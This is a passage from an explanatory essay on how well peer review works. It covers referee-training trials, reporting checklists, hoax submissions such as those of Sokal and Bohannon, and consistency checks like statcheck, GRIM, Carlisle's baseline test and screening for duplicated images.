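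The effect of this bias on what journals publish is less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions and found no significant difference between positive and negative studies. After adjustment for study quality, the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive studies (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96), which is compatible with either no bias or a large one. Discover magazine describes a later experiment on submissions to a 2015 conference that found a smaller effect than most earlier experiments. Its participants may have been unusually alert to the problem, because the division that ran the conference was known for its interest in open science.

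### What review changes in real papers

Planted errors show what referees miss in a test. For real papers, researchers can compare the submitted manuscript with the published version. Hopewell and colleagues did this for 93 randomised trials published in 2012 by the BMC series, a group of medical journals that post every draft and referee's report online. They checked each draft against CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report should contain.

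Most papers had two referees and went through two rounds of review. The typical paper gained words equal to 20% of its original length and lost 11%, but many gaps remained.

| Information | Papers that lacked it at submission | Papers that added it during review |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers generated the random allocation | 46 | 11 (24%) |
| How they kept the next allocation secret from recruiters | 59 | 9 (15%) |
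| Who knew which treatment patients received | 57 | 11 (19%) |
| Harms | 62 | 2 (3%) |
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 (51%) |

These gaps are less serious than the planted errors, since a trial can be sound even if its authors describe it badly. But a reader who doesn't know how the researchers allocated patients cannot rule out biased randomisation, the error that referees in the *BMJ* trial noticed most often.

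The main obstacle seems to be that referees do not raise the problem. They commented on randomisation or blinding in only 29 of the 93 papers, and in 27 of those the authors added or clarified something useful. *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?* found a similar pattern with treatment descriptions. In 57% of the published papers it examined, the description was not good enough for anyone to repeat the treatment. Referees and editors had overlooked most of these problems, but when they noticed one, the authors fixed it about two thirds of the time.

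Referees improved some papers in ways that matter to readers. In 27 cases, authors toned down a conclusion that went beyond their results. But referees also made some papers worse. They asked for extra analyses in 20 papers, and in 15 of those the authors added unplanned analyses without saying they were unplanned. This is the problem of analysis choices again. In three other papers, a referee's comments led the authors to overstate their conclusions.

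### Training referees

Referees may miss errors because nobody has taught them what to look for. The *BMJ* trial tested whether training helps. After reviewing the first paper, one group of referees attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third received no training.

On the second paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found 2.96 of the nine major errors, the home-study group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13. Training helped referees find about one more error per report. On the third paper, about six months after that, the figures were 3.18, 3.37 and 2.71. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for how well each referee had done at the start. All three groups found more errors than they had on the second paper, but the untrained group had the largest increase, which narrowed the gap.

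Training had a more lasting effect on recommendations. On the third paper, 91% of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Schroter and colleagues count this as an improvement because the papers were so bad. But training may have made referees harsher in general, and there was no sound paper for comparison to test this.

Other attempts have done no better. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) describes a four-year trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that paired new referees with experienced ones for their first three reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 referees, and found no effect on the quality of reports, though the trials varied a good deal. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses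 medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

These were all fairly light interventions. Years of statistical training might achieve more, but the evidence is mixed. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which referees with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) examined 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced referees and found that neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted how highly editors rated the reviews, though editors' ratings may be a poor guide to who finds errors.

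### Giving referees a checklist

With a checklist, referees can rely less on memory and judgement. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested an online tool called COBPeer, which breaks eight important CONSORT items into specific questions. Referees also use it to check whether researchers reported a different primary outcome (the main measure of success) from the one they registered. Researchers who registered pain after one day but reported pain after a week, for example, may have picked the result that looked better.

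The researchers recruited 119 people, mostly physicians, who had never refereed a trial. Each completed a short online course and then used the tool on one manuscript, having been told to take no more than 30 minutes. The researchers compared the participants' answers with the reports that the journals' own referees had written on the same 119 manuscripts. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, decided which items were really inadequate.

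The novices detected 86% of the incomplete CONSORT items, while the ordinary referees detected 20%. For switched outcomes, the figures were 61% and 11%. The difference is large, particularly as each manuscript had only one novice but an average of 2.5 ordinary referees.

The novices also raised more false alarms. Their false-positive rate, the share of adequate items wrongly flagged, was 39% for the CONSORT items, compared with 23% for the ordinary referees. For switched outcomes it was 23%, compared with 2%. Across all nine questions, the novices flagged about five items per manuscript, three correctly and two wrongly.

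Even so, the novices were right more often when they flagged an item. Of their 593 flags, 352 (59%) were right, compared with 80 of the ordinary referees' 211 (38%). Since 39% of all the items were inadequate, the ordinary referees did about as well as they would have by flagging items at random.

That comparison puts the ordinary referees at a disadvantage, because nobody had asked them to check these items and they had the rest of the paper to think about. The novices had one task and a tool designed for it, and they knew they were in a study. Chauvin and colleagues did not randomise anything, so their study cannot show whether the final papers would have been better.

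The tool worked much better for some questions than for others. On trial registration, the novices found 89% of the gaps and wrongly flagged only 5% of the adequate papers. On harms, they found 97% of the gaps but also flagged 92% of the adequate papers, so a flag did little to distinguish inadequate papers from adequate ones. One reason for the false alarms is that the tool counts an item as incomplete if any detail is missing, whereas the experts objected only to gaps that would hinder a systematic review, so some of the false alarms were probably real but minor omissions.

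Cochrane found that emailing referees to remind them about checklists probably has little or no effect on how completely authors report their trials. Hopewell and colleagues needed only 15 to 20 minutes to check a paper against CONSORT, and suggest that a trained editorial assistant could do this before the paper goes to referees. The referees could then spend their time on questions that need expertise, such as whether the method of randomisation was good.

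## Hoax and sting submissions

In a sting, somebody submits a paper so bad that no competent reader should accept it, without telling the journal or conference that it is a test, and waits for a decision. This tests the whole process, so it can expose an editor who never opens the file or a publisher that only wants the fee. A planted-error trial usually starts with referees who have agreed to take part, so it cannot expose a journal that has no referees. But a sting usually produces only an acceptance or a rejection, and a rejection doesn't show whether someone noticed the nonsense or the journal rejects nearly everything.

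### A parody in *Social Text*

In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies, which claimed that quantum gravity has progressive political implications. The article was a parody that called physical reality "at bottom a social and linguistic construct" and likened an axiom about equal sets to equality in feminist politics. Three weeks later, Sokal revealed the hoax in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, an article in the magazine *Lingua Franca*. He explained that he wanted to see whether a leading journal would print nonsense that sounded good and flattered its editors' politics. He had written the parody so that any physics undergraduate would recognise it as a spoof, and he concluded that parts of the American academic left had become intellectually lazy.

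The editors of *Social Text* had consulted no physicist and no outside referee. One of them, Andrew Ross, gave their account in a message that Windward (1996) forwarded to a mailing list as *Re: Sokal article*. He said that the journal did not use referees and that its editors saw it partly as a political magazine. They found the article "a little hokey" and asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes. When he resisted, they set it aside until they were planning an issue on disputes about science, where they thought it would interest readers as an example of how a physicist approaches philosophy. The article had four readings, all positive, and thirty years later Bruce Robbins, Ross's co-editor at the time, calls accepting it a "dumb mistake" in *Belittled Magazine*.

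Ross's explanation does little to defend the journal. In a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller suggested that the editors either could not tell a spoof from an argument or wanted a physicist on their side so badly that they printed a paper they thought was hokey.

Sokal's hoax cannot show how well referees work, because no referee saw the article. It also reveals little about cultural studies as a whole. Sokal (1997) accepted this in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, writing that publication proved only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty. His case against the wider field rested on the article's quotations, which were real statements about science by prominent intellectuals. Readers can judge that case by looking up the quotations, and it would be just as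 strong if *Social Text* had rejected the article.

### Computer-generated papers

In 2005, three graduate students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates fake computer-science papers with figures and citations. According to Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (2014), they submitted its output to conferences to test the conferences' quality control. The program uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with text. One rule might turn SENTENCE into "We show that NOUN and NOUN are ADJECTIVE", and other rules then fill in technical terms. The result is grammatical and uses the right vocabulary but means nothing. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, warns that nonspecialists can easily mistake it for scholarship, especially if they aren't paying close attention.

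Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers* reports that the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé found papers written with SCIgen in more than 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. The engineering society IEEE had published more than 100 of them and the publisher Springer 16. Springer then searched its database and found two more, as it announced in *Second update on SCIgen-generated papers*. One of the conferences, held in Chengdu in 2013, claimed on its website to review every manuscript for "merits and contents", according to Gizmodo's *Over 120 spoof papers withdrawn from major journal publishers*.

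Nobody knows how many generated papers the conferences rejected, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Some of the people who submitted them may have wanted a publication for their CV rather than a test of the conference. Conferences also don't always review papers the way journals do. But a specialist who read a page of SCIgen's output would almost certainly notice that something was wrong, so the conferences probably accepted most of these papers because no specialist had read them.

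### A fake cancer drug sent to 304 journals

John Bohannon, a biologist and journalist, ran a much larger sting for the journal *Science* in 2013. His paper reported that a molecule from a lichen inhibits the growth of cancer cells, and it contained errors that he thought anyone with more than high-school chemistry should spot. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) describes how he wrote a program to swap in different molecules, lichens and cancer cells. The hundreds of resulting papers had the same scientific content, so he could compare the journals' responses. He sent them to 304 open-access (free-to-read) journals that charged authors a fee to publish.

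Bohannon made any layout changes a journal asked for. If a journal raised a serious scientific problem, he made additions such as more photographs of lichens but left the fatal flaws in place. He withdrew the paper whenever a journal accepted it.

By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, so 62% of the 255 decisions were acceptances. Another 20 journals were still considering it, and 29 appeared to have been abandoned. According to infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013), only 36 journals sent comments that identified the flaws, and 16 of those accepted the paper anyway.

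The other 141 acceptances came without comments on the flaws, and so did at least 78 of the rejections. Some editors may have seen the problems and rejected the paper without explaining why, while others may have found it dull or unsuitable. The 98 rejections therefore do not show that 98 journals reviewed the paper properly. After one acceptance, Bohannon, writing as the fictitious author, told the editor that the paper was fatally flawed and should be retracted, but the editor replied that a correction would be enough.

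Bohannon called the results evidence of a "Wild West" in academic publishing. PLOS co-founder Michael Eisen objected that Bohannon had sent nothing to subscription journals, so nobody could tell whether they would have done better. *Openly accessible* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2013) also quotes Peter Suber of the Harvard Open Access Project, who said that the sting exposed low-quality or dishonest journals, not open access as such.

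Bohannon told Retraction Watch that he had considered including subscription journals, but they usually take months to decide and sometimes more than a year. He also told CJR that he had tested every fee-charging open-access journal. That would rule out an unlucky sample, but he still had no subscription journals to compare them with. He said he was not claiming anything about how the two compared, but many readers would have inferred a comparison from the press release, which promised to expose "the dark side of open-access publishing".

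The overall acceptance rate also depends on where he found the journals. He took 121 from the librarian Jeffrey Beall's list of possibly "predatory" publishers, which take authors' fees without providing proper review. Another 167 came from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which is supposed to list respectable ones, and 16 were on both lists. *Scientific Hoaxes and the Predatory Paradox* (Koerber, 2023) gives the acceptance rates as 82% for publishers on Beall's list and 45% for those in the directory. If 90% of the journals that reached a decision had come from the directory and the rest from Beall's list, the overall rate would have been about 49% instead of 62%.

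The 45% figure is more worrying than the 82%, because Beall had already warned people about the publishers on his list. Journals owned by the well-known publishers Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage also accepted the paper. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal that critics had often accused of low standards, rejected it and was the only journal to raise its potential ethical problems.

### The "grievance studies" papers

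In 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 hoax papers and submitted them under pseudonyms to peer-reviewed journals, mostly ones about gender, sexuality and race, fields they called "grievance studies". One paper described dog parks as places of "rampant canine rape culture". By the time they revealed the project in October 2018, journals had accepted seven of the papers and put four of those online. The three had given up on six others and were still trying to publish the remaining seven, according to Times Higher Education.

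The sociologist al-Gharbi (2018) reports that the hoaxers had to go public early because someone discovered the hoax. They presented the acceptances as proof that groupthink and motivated reasoning dominate research on race, gender and sexuality, as well as sociology as a whole.

Because the journals were peer-reviewed, these acceptances are better evidence about refereeing than Sokal's was. But "seven out of 20" counts each paper once, however many journals it was submitted to. A paper rejected by two journals and accepted by a third counts only as an acceptance. The figure therefore does not show how likely a journal in these fields would be to accept a hoax.

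The authors also did not submit equivalent papers to journals in other fields, so they could not show that the fields they targeted were worse. Five years earlier, most journals that reached a decision on Bohannon's cancer paper had accepted it, although many of them were much weaker than the journals in this project. Lax refereeing in gender studies would be a serious problem even if other fields had it too, but in that case it would not support the authors' claim that the field's politics were to blame.

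Another difficulty is that some of the papers, including the one on dog parks, reported invented observations. In 1996, the literary scholar Stanley Fish argued that Sokal's deception undermined his experiment, because scholars must be able to trust one another. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Paul Boghossian (not the Peter Boghossian of the 2018 papers) replied in Lingua Franca. They agreed that referees have to take reported data on trust, but argued that Sokal had reported no data and that anyone could see how bad his argument was.

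By that standard, the 2018 papers with invented observations were a weaker test. A referee who believed the data might reasonably think that a strange result deserved publication. Referees at *Anaesthesia* similarly had little reason to suspect the invented patients in many of its trials. Bohannon's data were invented too, but his paper contained deliberate errors that a referee could find without doubting the data. The dog-park paper is fairly judged by whether its conclusions would have been acceptable if the observations had been real.

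Some critics objected to the project's politics. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), writing on the LSE's gender studies blog, placed it in a history of attacks on scholarship about gender, sexuality and race. Their criticism is a reason to be careful about how the hoaxers chose their targets and presented their results, but the hoaxers' motives don't affect whether the referees' decisions were good.

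### Deceiving editors

Researchers who run stings lie to people who have not agreed to take part and use up the time of editors and volunteer referees. Koerber cites critics who complained that Bohannon wasted journals' resources without apologising and broke the rule against submitting the same work to several journals at once. Portland State University, where Peter Boghossian taught, found that he had violated the rights of the people he deceived, according to the notes to an interview with the three authors by FIRE, a free-speech organisation.

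Sokal conceded that deception undercuts trust, but he pointed out that all his sources were real and argued that editors should judge an argument regardless of who wrote it or whether the author believes it. The more general defence of deception is that editors would behave differently if warned, and a journal that publishes anything for a fee is unlikely to agree to be tested.

A gentler option for established journals is to agree to receive a test paper at an unannounced time. The *BMJ* trial in which some referees did not know they were being studied also involved deception, but the journal's own editors helped run it. The journals that agreed would probably be the more careful ones, so this scheme could not replace stings on the worst journals.

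A hoax can also do lasting damage if the journal publishes it. In 2015, Bohannon and colleagues ran a real but worthless trial with 15 participants and reported that chocolate speeds up weight loss. *International Archives of Medicine* published the paper for 600 euros and later retracted it. Koerber found that 28 publications had cited it by May 2022, eight of them to support a scientific claim without mentioning the retraction. Bohannon's lichen papers did no such harm because he withdrew them once they were accepted, when he already had the decisions he was studying. Later stings should also withdraw papers on acceptance.

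### Reading the results

A single accepted hoax shows that a journal can fail, but not how often it does. If a journal catches 95% of hoaxes and 20 people each send it one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the decisions are independent). Anyone who succeeds will probably publicise the result, while those who are rejected may never mention theirs.

An acceptance rate across many journals is much more informative than a single acceptance, if the researchers report every submission. Bohannon's 62% acceptance rate is good evidence of how the journals he chose handled an obviously bad paper. It is not an estimate of how much of the published literature is nonsense, because most authors don't submit nonsense and some journals publish far more papers than others.

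A low acceptance rate for hoaxes can be misleading. A journal that picks a tenth of its submissions by lottery will accept only 10% of hoaxes. A careful but less selective journal might accept 15% of hoaxes and 80% of sound papers, so it would look worse in a sting even though it is much better at telling sound papers from hoaxes. To measure that ability, researchers would have to send a sound version of a paper to some journals and a flawed version to others, chosen at random, and compare the acceptance rates. The difference would be 65 percentage points for journals like the careful one and zero for those that use a lottery.

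*The Science Peer Review Sting Where the Fault Lies* suggests comparing open-access with subscription journals by submitting bogus papers to both, perhaps matching the journals for field, age and impact factor (a measure of how often a journal is cited). It predicts that open-access journals would still accept more of the papers.

Comparing fields is harder, because a sociology journal and a chemistry journal cannot review the same paper. Each field would need its own papers, with flaws that are equally obvious to its own specialists. Researchers could check this by first showing the sound and flawed versions to independent specialists in each field without saying which was which. If the specialists in one field couldn't tell the versions apart, the problem might lie with the field's standards and not just with careless refereeing, which is what the 2018 hoaxers wanted to prove.

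Such a study would also have to be large. If journals in one field accept 60% of flawed papers and those in another accept 40%, researchers would need about 95 journals in each field to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those journals would receive only the flawed versions, and the sound versions would have to go to others. Some specialised fields don't have that many journals.

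## Checking the numbers, images and wording of a paper

A reader who doubts a published paper often has only the paper to go on, because the authors may never answer a request for their data. The reader can still check whether the numbers are consistent with each other, whether images that should differ actually do, and whether a person wrote the text. These checks often require no knowledge of the subject.

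### Recomputing a p-value

Many papers report a statistical test as three numbers. The test statistic measures how far the data depart from what one would expect if there were no effect. The degrees of freedom reflect the number of people and groups. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least that large if there were no effect. The first two numbers determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it.

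Suppose a paper reports "*F*(2, 56) = 1.203, *p* < .001", where 2 and 56 are the degrees of freedom. When the first of these is 2, the p-value has a simple formula, in which *d* is the second:

*p* = (1 + 2*F*/*d*)^(−*d*/2)

This gives 0.31, so the printed result is far from significant. But the calculation cannot show which of the printed numbers is wrong. If the decimal point is misplaced and *F* was really 12.03, the formula gives 0.00005 and the paper's conclusion stands.

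The example comes from Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), who automated such calculations in a free program called statcheck. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* describes how it works. The program converts an article to plain text, finds test results in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. For example, it accepts "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05" even though the recomputed p-value is .055, because *t* may have been rounded down from 2.05, which gives .0498.

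"The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)" reports the results of running statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values from reported test statistics, on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. The program found readable test results in 16,695 of them. Of these, 49.6% had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and 12.9% had a mismatch that changed whether the result was significant. The rates for individual p-values were lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, because one mismatch is enough to count an article and the median article reported 11 p-values. Errors did not become more common between 1985 and 2013.

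The serious mismatches were more common among results that authors had called significant (1.56%) than among those called non-significant (0.97%). Some authors may have rounded in their own favour, or checked a result less carefully when it was the one they wanted. Journals may also have preferred papers in which an accidental error produced a significant result. The printed numbers are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

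### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

The program's developers tested it against results that people had checked by hand. *The validity of the tool statcheck* reports a detection rate between 85.3% and 100% and a false-positive rate between 0% and 4%, depending on the settings. In a later postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, the psychologist Thomas Schmidt (2016) used their data to calculate a detection rate of only 52%. He found that among 1,120 test results, statcheck correctly flagged 29, wrongly flagged 19 and missed an estimated 27 errors.

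The two sides disagree mainly about what to count as a miss. Statcheck did not recognise 435 of the 1,120 results. If 5% of those were wrong, which is Schmidt's estimate for the whole set, they account for about 22 of the 27 misses. Without those 22, statcheck found 29 of 34 errors, or 85%, which matches the lower end of the developers' range. That range is the right one for results the program can read, while Schmidt's figure is the right one for judging whether a paper is free of errors when statcheck reports none.

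Statcheck can read only a narrow range of formats. In the developers' first comparison with a manual search, it picked up 67.5% of the results. It missed most of the others because they were in tables or had an extra number between the test statistic and the p-value. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) tried the program on 187 short made-up results. An extra space or a semicolon in place of a comma could make it miss a result, and it misread many unfamiliar statistics as chi-square tests, a common test for counts. Böschen chose the examples to expose such failures, so they cannot show how often statcheck fails on real papers. But many of the examples contained typing slips that one would want a spellchecker to catch.

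False alarms often come from good statistical practice. Researchers who run several tests on the same data, or whose data break an assumption of the test, may adjust the p-value upwards but report the original test statistic. Statcheck then reports a mismatch. One of Schmidt's own papers gave "*F*(3, 21) = 3.37, *p* = .053" after such an adjustment. Statcheck recomputed the p-value as .038 and flagged the difference as an error that changed the conclusion. Of the 18 results it flagged in that paper, 4 were real mistakes. Statcheck would not have flagged a p-value that should have been adjusted but wasn't.

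Nuijten and colleagues argue that adjustments are too rare to distort their totals, since only 0.3% of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of the best-known one. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers on his computer, though his collection was not a random sample either. The dispute matters more for researchers whose papers are flagged than for the overall error rate. When Chris Hartgerink, one of Nuijten's co-authors, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 papers and posted the reports on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research, some of the papers' authors felt publicly accused. Since 2017, the psychology publisher PsychOpen has run statcheck on accepted articles and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication, when a false alarm requires only a short explanation.

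### Means and spreads that cannot exist

Statcheck needs a complete test result, but sometimes a reader needs only the sample size to show that a reported mean is impossible. Suppose 28 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the paper reports an average of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of 28 ratings can average 5.19.

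Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced this check as GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". In *The GRIM Test*, they applied it to 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 contained means that they could test. Of those, 36 had at least one apparently impossible mean, and 16 of those 36 had several.

GRIM catches fewer errors as samples grow. The possible averages for *n* people are 1/*n* apart. If a paper rounds to two decimals and *n* is below 100, only *n* of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so GRIM catches a randomly mistaken mean with probability 1 − *n*/100. That is 72% for 28 people and 20% for 80. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal value is possible and the check is useless. Questionnaires that average several questions reach this limit with fewer people, because the limit depends on the total number of answers. With four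 questions each, 28 people give 112 answers, so any mean passes.

GRIM also assumes that the printed sample size applies to the mean being checked. In the mood example, one person may have skipped the question. The other 27 could then have a total of 140, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19. A scale that allowed quarter points would also explain the number, as would a typing error. A reader who finds an impossible mean should ask the authors how many people answered before suspecting anything worse.

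GRIM says nothing about the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. As Allard recounts in a post on the subject, Jordan Anaya followed it a few months later with GRIMMER, which covers standard deviations. It relies on the fact that the squares of whole numbers also add up to a whole number. For *n* answers *x* with standard deviation *s*:

Σ*x*² = (*n* − 1)*s*² + (Σ*x*)²/*n*

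Suppose ten people give whole-number answers with a reported mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 1.20. Their answers add up to 35. Allowing for rounding, the standard deviation lies between 1.195 and 1.205, which puts the sum of the squared answers between 135.35 and 135.57. That range contains no whole number, so no ten answers fit. The sum of the squares must also be odd, because the answers add up to an odd number, and odd numbers have odd squares while even numbers have even ones. This rules out a sum of 136, so the nearest possible standard deviations are 1.18 and 1.27. GRIMMER, which makes these checks, has the same weaknesses as GRIM with large samples and missing answers.

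If the mean and standard deviation are both possible, the SPRITE method can search for sets of answers that would produce them. It starts with any set that has the right total, then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which keeps the mean fixed, until the standard deviation matches. Suppose 20 people use a scale from 1 to 5, and their answers have a mean of 4.80 and a standard deviation of 0.89. The only set that fits is nineteen 5s and one 1. If the paper also reports that nobody answered below 3, the reported figures can't all be correct. Otherwise, the person who answered 1 may have misread the scale.

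SPRITE rarely gives such a clear result. With a larger sample and a mean near the middle of the scale, thousands of different sets of data may fit, and SPRITE cannot show which one the researchers had. It also needs the correct ends of the scale. If the researchers used a scale of 0 to 5 but reported it as 1 to 5, SPRITE may find no set that fits, even though the data are sound.

### Groups that differ too much or too little

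Randomised trials allow another check. They assign treatments by chance, so the groups should differ slightly in age, weight and other characteristics at the start. Carlisle, who surveyed the trials sent to *Anaesthesia*, developed a test of whether these differences are about the size chance would produce. Differences that are too large suggest a fault in the allocation, while differences that are too small may mean that somebody invented the figures without realising how much real groups vary.

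If the weights in two groups of 100 people have a standard deviation of 15 kg, the group averages will typically differ by around 2 kg (the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/100), or 2.1). The chance that they differ by less than a tenth of that is about 8%, which is unremarkable. But the probability that five unrelated measurements would all match this closely is 0.08⁵, or about one in 300,000.

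In *Can we trust the data?* (2024), Carlisle describes how he reviewed trials of drugs for nausea after surgery. The review included 737 trials, and its publisher has since retracted it. He later applied his test to 5,087 trials from eight journals. More than 80 had extreme results, according to *The Pharmaceutical Journal*. According to ANZCA's *Catching the fraudsters in medical research* (2019), *Anaesthesia* has screened every trial it has received since 2017, and one of the journal's editors had reported more than 30 suspect trials by 2019.

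One objection is that baseline measurements are usually related. Height, weight and body-mass index are correlated, so if one happens to match closely, the others are likely to match too. A test that treats them as independent exaggerates how surprising the result is. In the example above, five perfectly correlated measurements would have an 8% chance of all matching, rather than one in 300,000.

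The test also assumes that the paper labels its numbers correctly. Authors sometimes print the standard error of a mean and call it the standard deviation. In a group of 100, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so an ordinary difference between groups looks ten times too large. Rounding can distort the result too, particularly when a measurement varies little. Some trials balance their groups on age or sex, which makes the groups more alike than chance alone would.

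Even a very strict threshold will flag some sound trials in a large survey. A test that wrongly flags one trial in 1,000 would flag about five of 5,087. A trial can also be flagged correctly even though nobody invented data. PREDIMED, the Mediterranean diet trial, had faulty randomisation and was republished after its retraction. An extreme result is a good reason to ask for individual patient data, but rejecting a trial on that basis alone would be unfair.

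### Images that appear twice

Biomedical papers often rely on photographs, such as pictures of cells or protein bands on a gel. If a paper presents the same photograph as the result of two different experiments, at least one label must be wrong. The duplicate may be an exact copy, or it may be rotated, cropped differently or partly altered.

For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang examined 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. They found problematic duplication in 3.8%, and at least half of those had images with features suggesting deliberate manipulation. Bik found the duplicates by eye. On her blog, Microbiome Digest, she wrote that screening the papers and reporting the problems took almost all her free time for two years.

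In *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018), Casadevall told Retraction Watch how he, Bik and Fang confirmed duplicated images in a later study. Bik sent each suspected duplicate to the other two, and they counted it only if all three agreed. This probably kept false positives low, but Casadevall and Fang saw only what Bik had noticed, so they could not catch what she missed. The 3.8% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. It also excludes any false image that appears only once, such as a genuine photograph from an unrelated experiment.

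Many duplicates are accidental. A researcher with dozens of similar files may paste the wrong one into a figure, or forget to replace a placeholder. Bik, Fang and colleagues (2018) found duplicates in 59 of 960 papers in the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*. *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* reports that these led to 41 corrections, 5 retractions and 13 cases with no action. They concluded that most of the duplicates came from mistakes in preparing the figures.

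This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that at least half looked deliberate, but the two studies used papers from different sources and different evidence. In 2016, the team judged how the images looked. A rotated or altered copy does suggest intent, because it is hard to produce by pasting the wrong file. In 2018, they could also consider what the authors said and whether they had the originals. That is better evidence, although an author who can supply a replacement image has not necessarily shown that the first one was an accident.

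Journals can catch duplicated images before publication. In 2002, the *Journal of Cell Biology* began screening the images in all accepted manuscripts, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Image manipulation cleaning up the scholarly record* (2016). Publishers now also use commercial software, such as Imagetwin and Proofig, to search for matching areas, including ones that have been rotated or resized. An editor still has to look at each match, because a paper may legitimately show the same control experiment twice.

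It is important for a person to check the figures a program flags, because few papers have problematic duplication. Suppose 3.8% of papers have it, and the program flags 90% of those papers and 5% of the others. Only about 42% of its flags will be right. An editor who looks at each flagged figure can dismiss most of the wrong ones within minutes, so the program could still save much of the work that took Bik two years.

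### Tortured phrases

The wording of a paper can suggest that its authors copied it. Plagiarism software looks for passages that match earlier publications, and people evade it with programs that swap words for synonyms. These programs don't recognise technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" can become "counterfeit consciousness" and "breast cancer" can become "bosom peril". *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gave these expressions their name. Labbé, a computer scientist, had earlier found the SCIgen papers in conference proceedings.

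They built the Problematic Paper Screener, a website that searches published papers for a list of tortured phrases. It now screens 130 million publications every week and has eight more detectors for other kinds of suspect content, as Cabanac explains in *Problematic Paper Screener*. The search only selects candidates for people to assess. IRIT, the Toulouse laboratory that hosts the site, invites visitors to check flagged papers and report whether they were flagged correctly.

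A single tortured phrase is weak evidence of misconduct, because authors who are unsure of their English may run their own honest text through a translation or paraphrasing program, and articles about tortured phrases have to quote them. A dozen in one paper are much harder to excuse. Whatever the cause, nobody who knew the subject can have read the text carefully before publication, since a cancer specialist would notice "bosom peril" in place of "breast cancer". The phrases therefore show that refereeing failed, even when the data are genuine.

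The screener can only find phrases that someone has already put on its list. It also works only if the text was reworded with software crude enough to mangle established terms. A modern language model can reword a stolen paragraph and keep those terms intact, so the absence of tortured phrases in a recent paper is weak evidence of where the text came from. The method is probably most useful for finding older papers that are still in print.

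### What changes when the raw data arrive

Carlisle's survey of trials sent to *Anaesthesia* gives a rough idea of how much these checks miss. As described earlier, he identified false data in 44% of the trials with a patient-level spreadsheet and 2% of those without. He called a trial a "zombie" if it had so much false data that he thought nobody could trust any of its results. According to Medical Brief, he put only 1% of the trials without a spreadsheet in this category.

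Selection explains part of the gap between 44% and 2%. Without a spreadsheet, he identified false data in 6 of 373 trials. If those verdicts were correct, his detection rate depends on how many of the 373 had false data. If false data were as common among them as among the other trials, about 163 had false data and he found 4% of those. If the true share was 10%, he found 6 out of 37, or 16%. For him to have found half, only about 3% of the 373 trials could have had false data.

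Passing the check is weak evidence that a trial's data are sound. If 10% of trials contain false data and the check detects 16% of those, a trial that passes still has about an 8.5% chance of containing false data.

Most numerical checks look for printed figures that do not fit together. They can catch somebody who makes up a table of averages, because the table may well include an impossible mean. But if somebody makes up a whole spreadsheet and analyses it with ordinary software, the p-values will match their test statistics and the means will pass GRIM. Copied rows and repeated sequences, like those Carlisle found, are visible only in the spreadsheet itself.

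Bramley's *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (2024), a later study of trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, also found that problematic trials were hard to identify from the manuscript. They all came from single centres and had about 20% fewer authors on average, but nothing else reliably distinguished them. Many honest trials also share these features. Bramley adds that identifying a problematic trial often depends on individual patient data, which readers frequently cannot get once the trial is published.

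### INSPECT-SR

People who write systematic reviews often face this difficulty, and a single invented trial can change their conclusions. They use standard tools to assess how well researchers designed and ran a trial, assuming it took place as described. A fabricated trial can score highly because someone who invents results can just as easily invent a perfect method.

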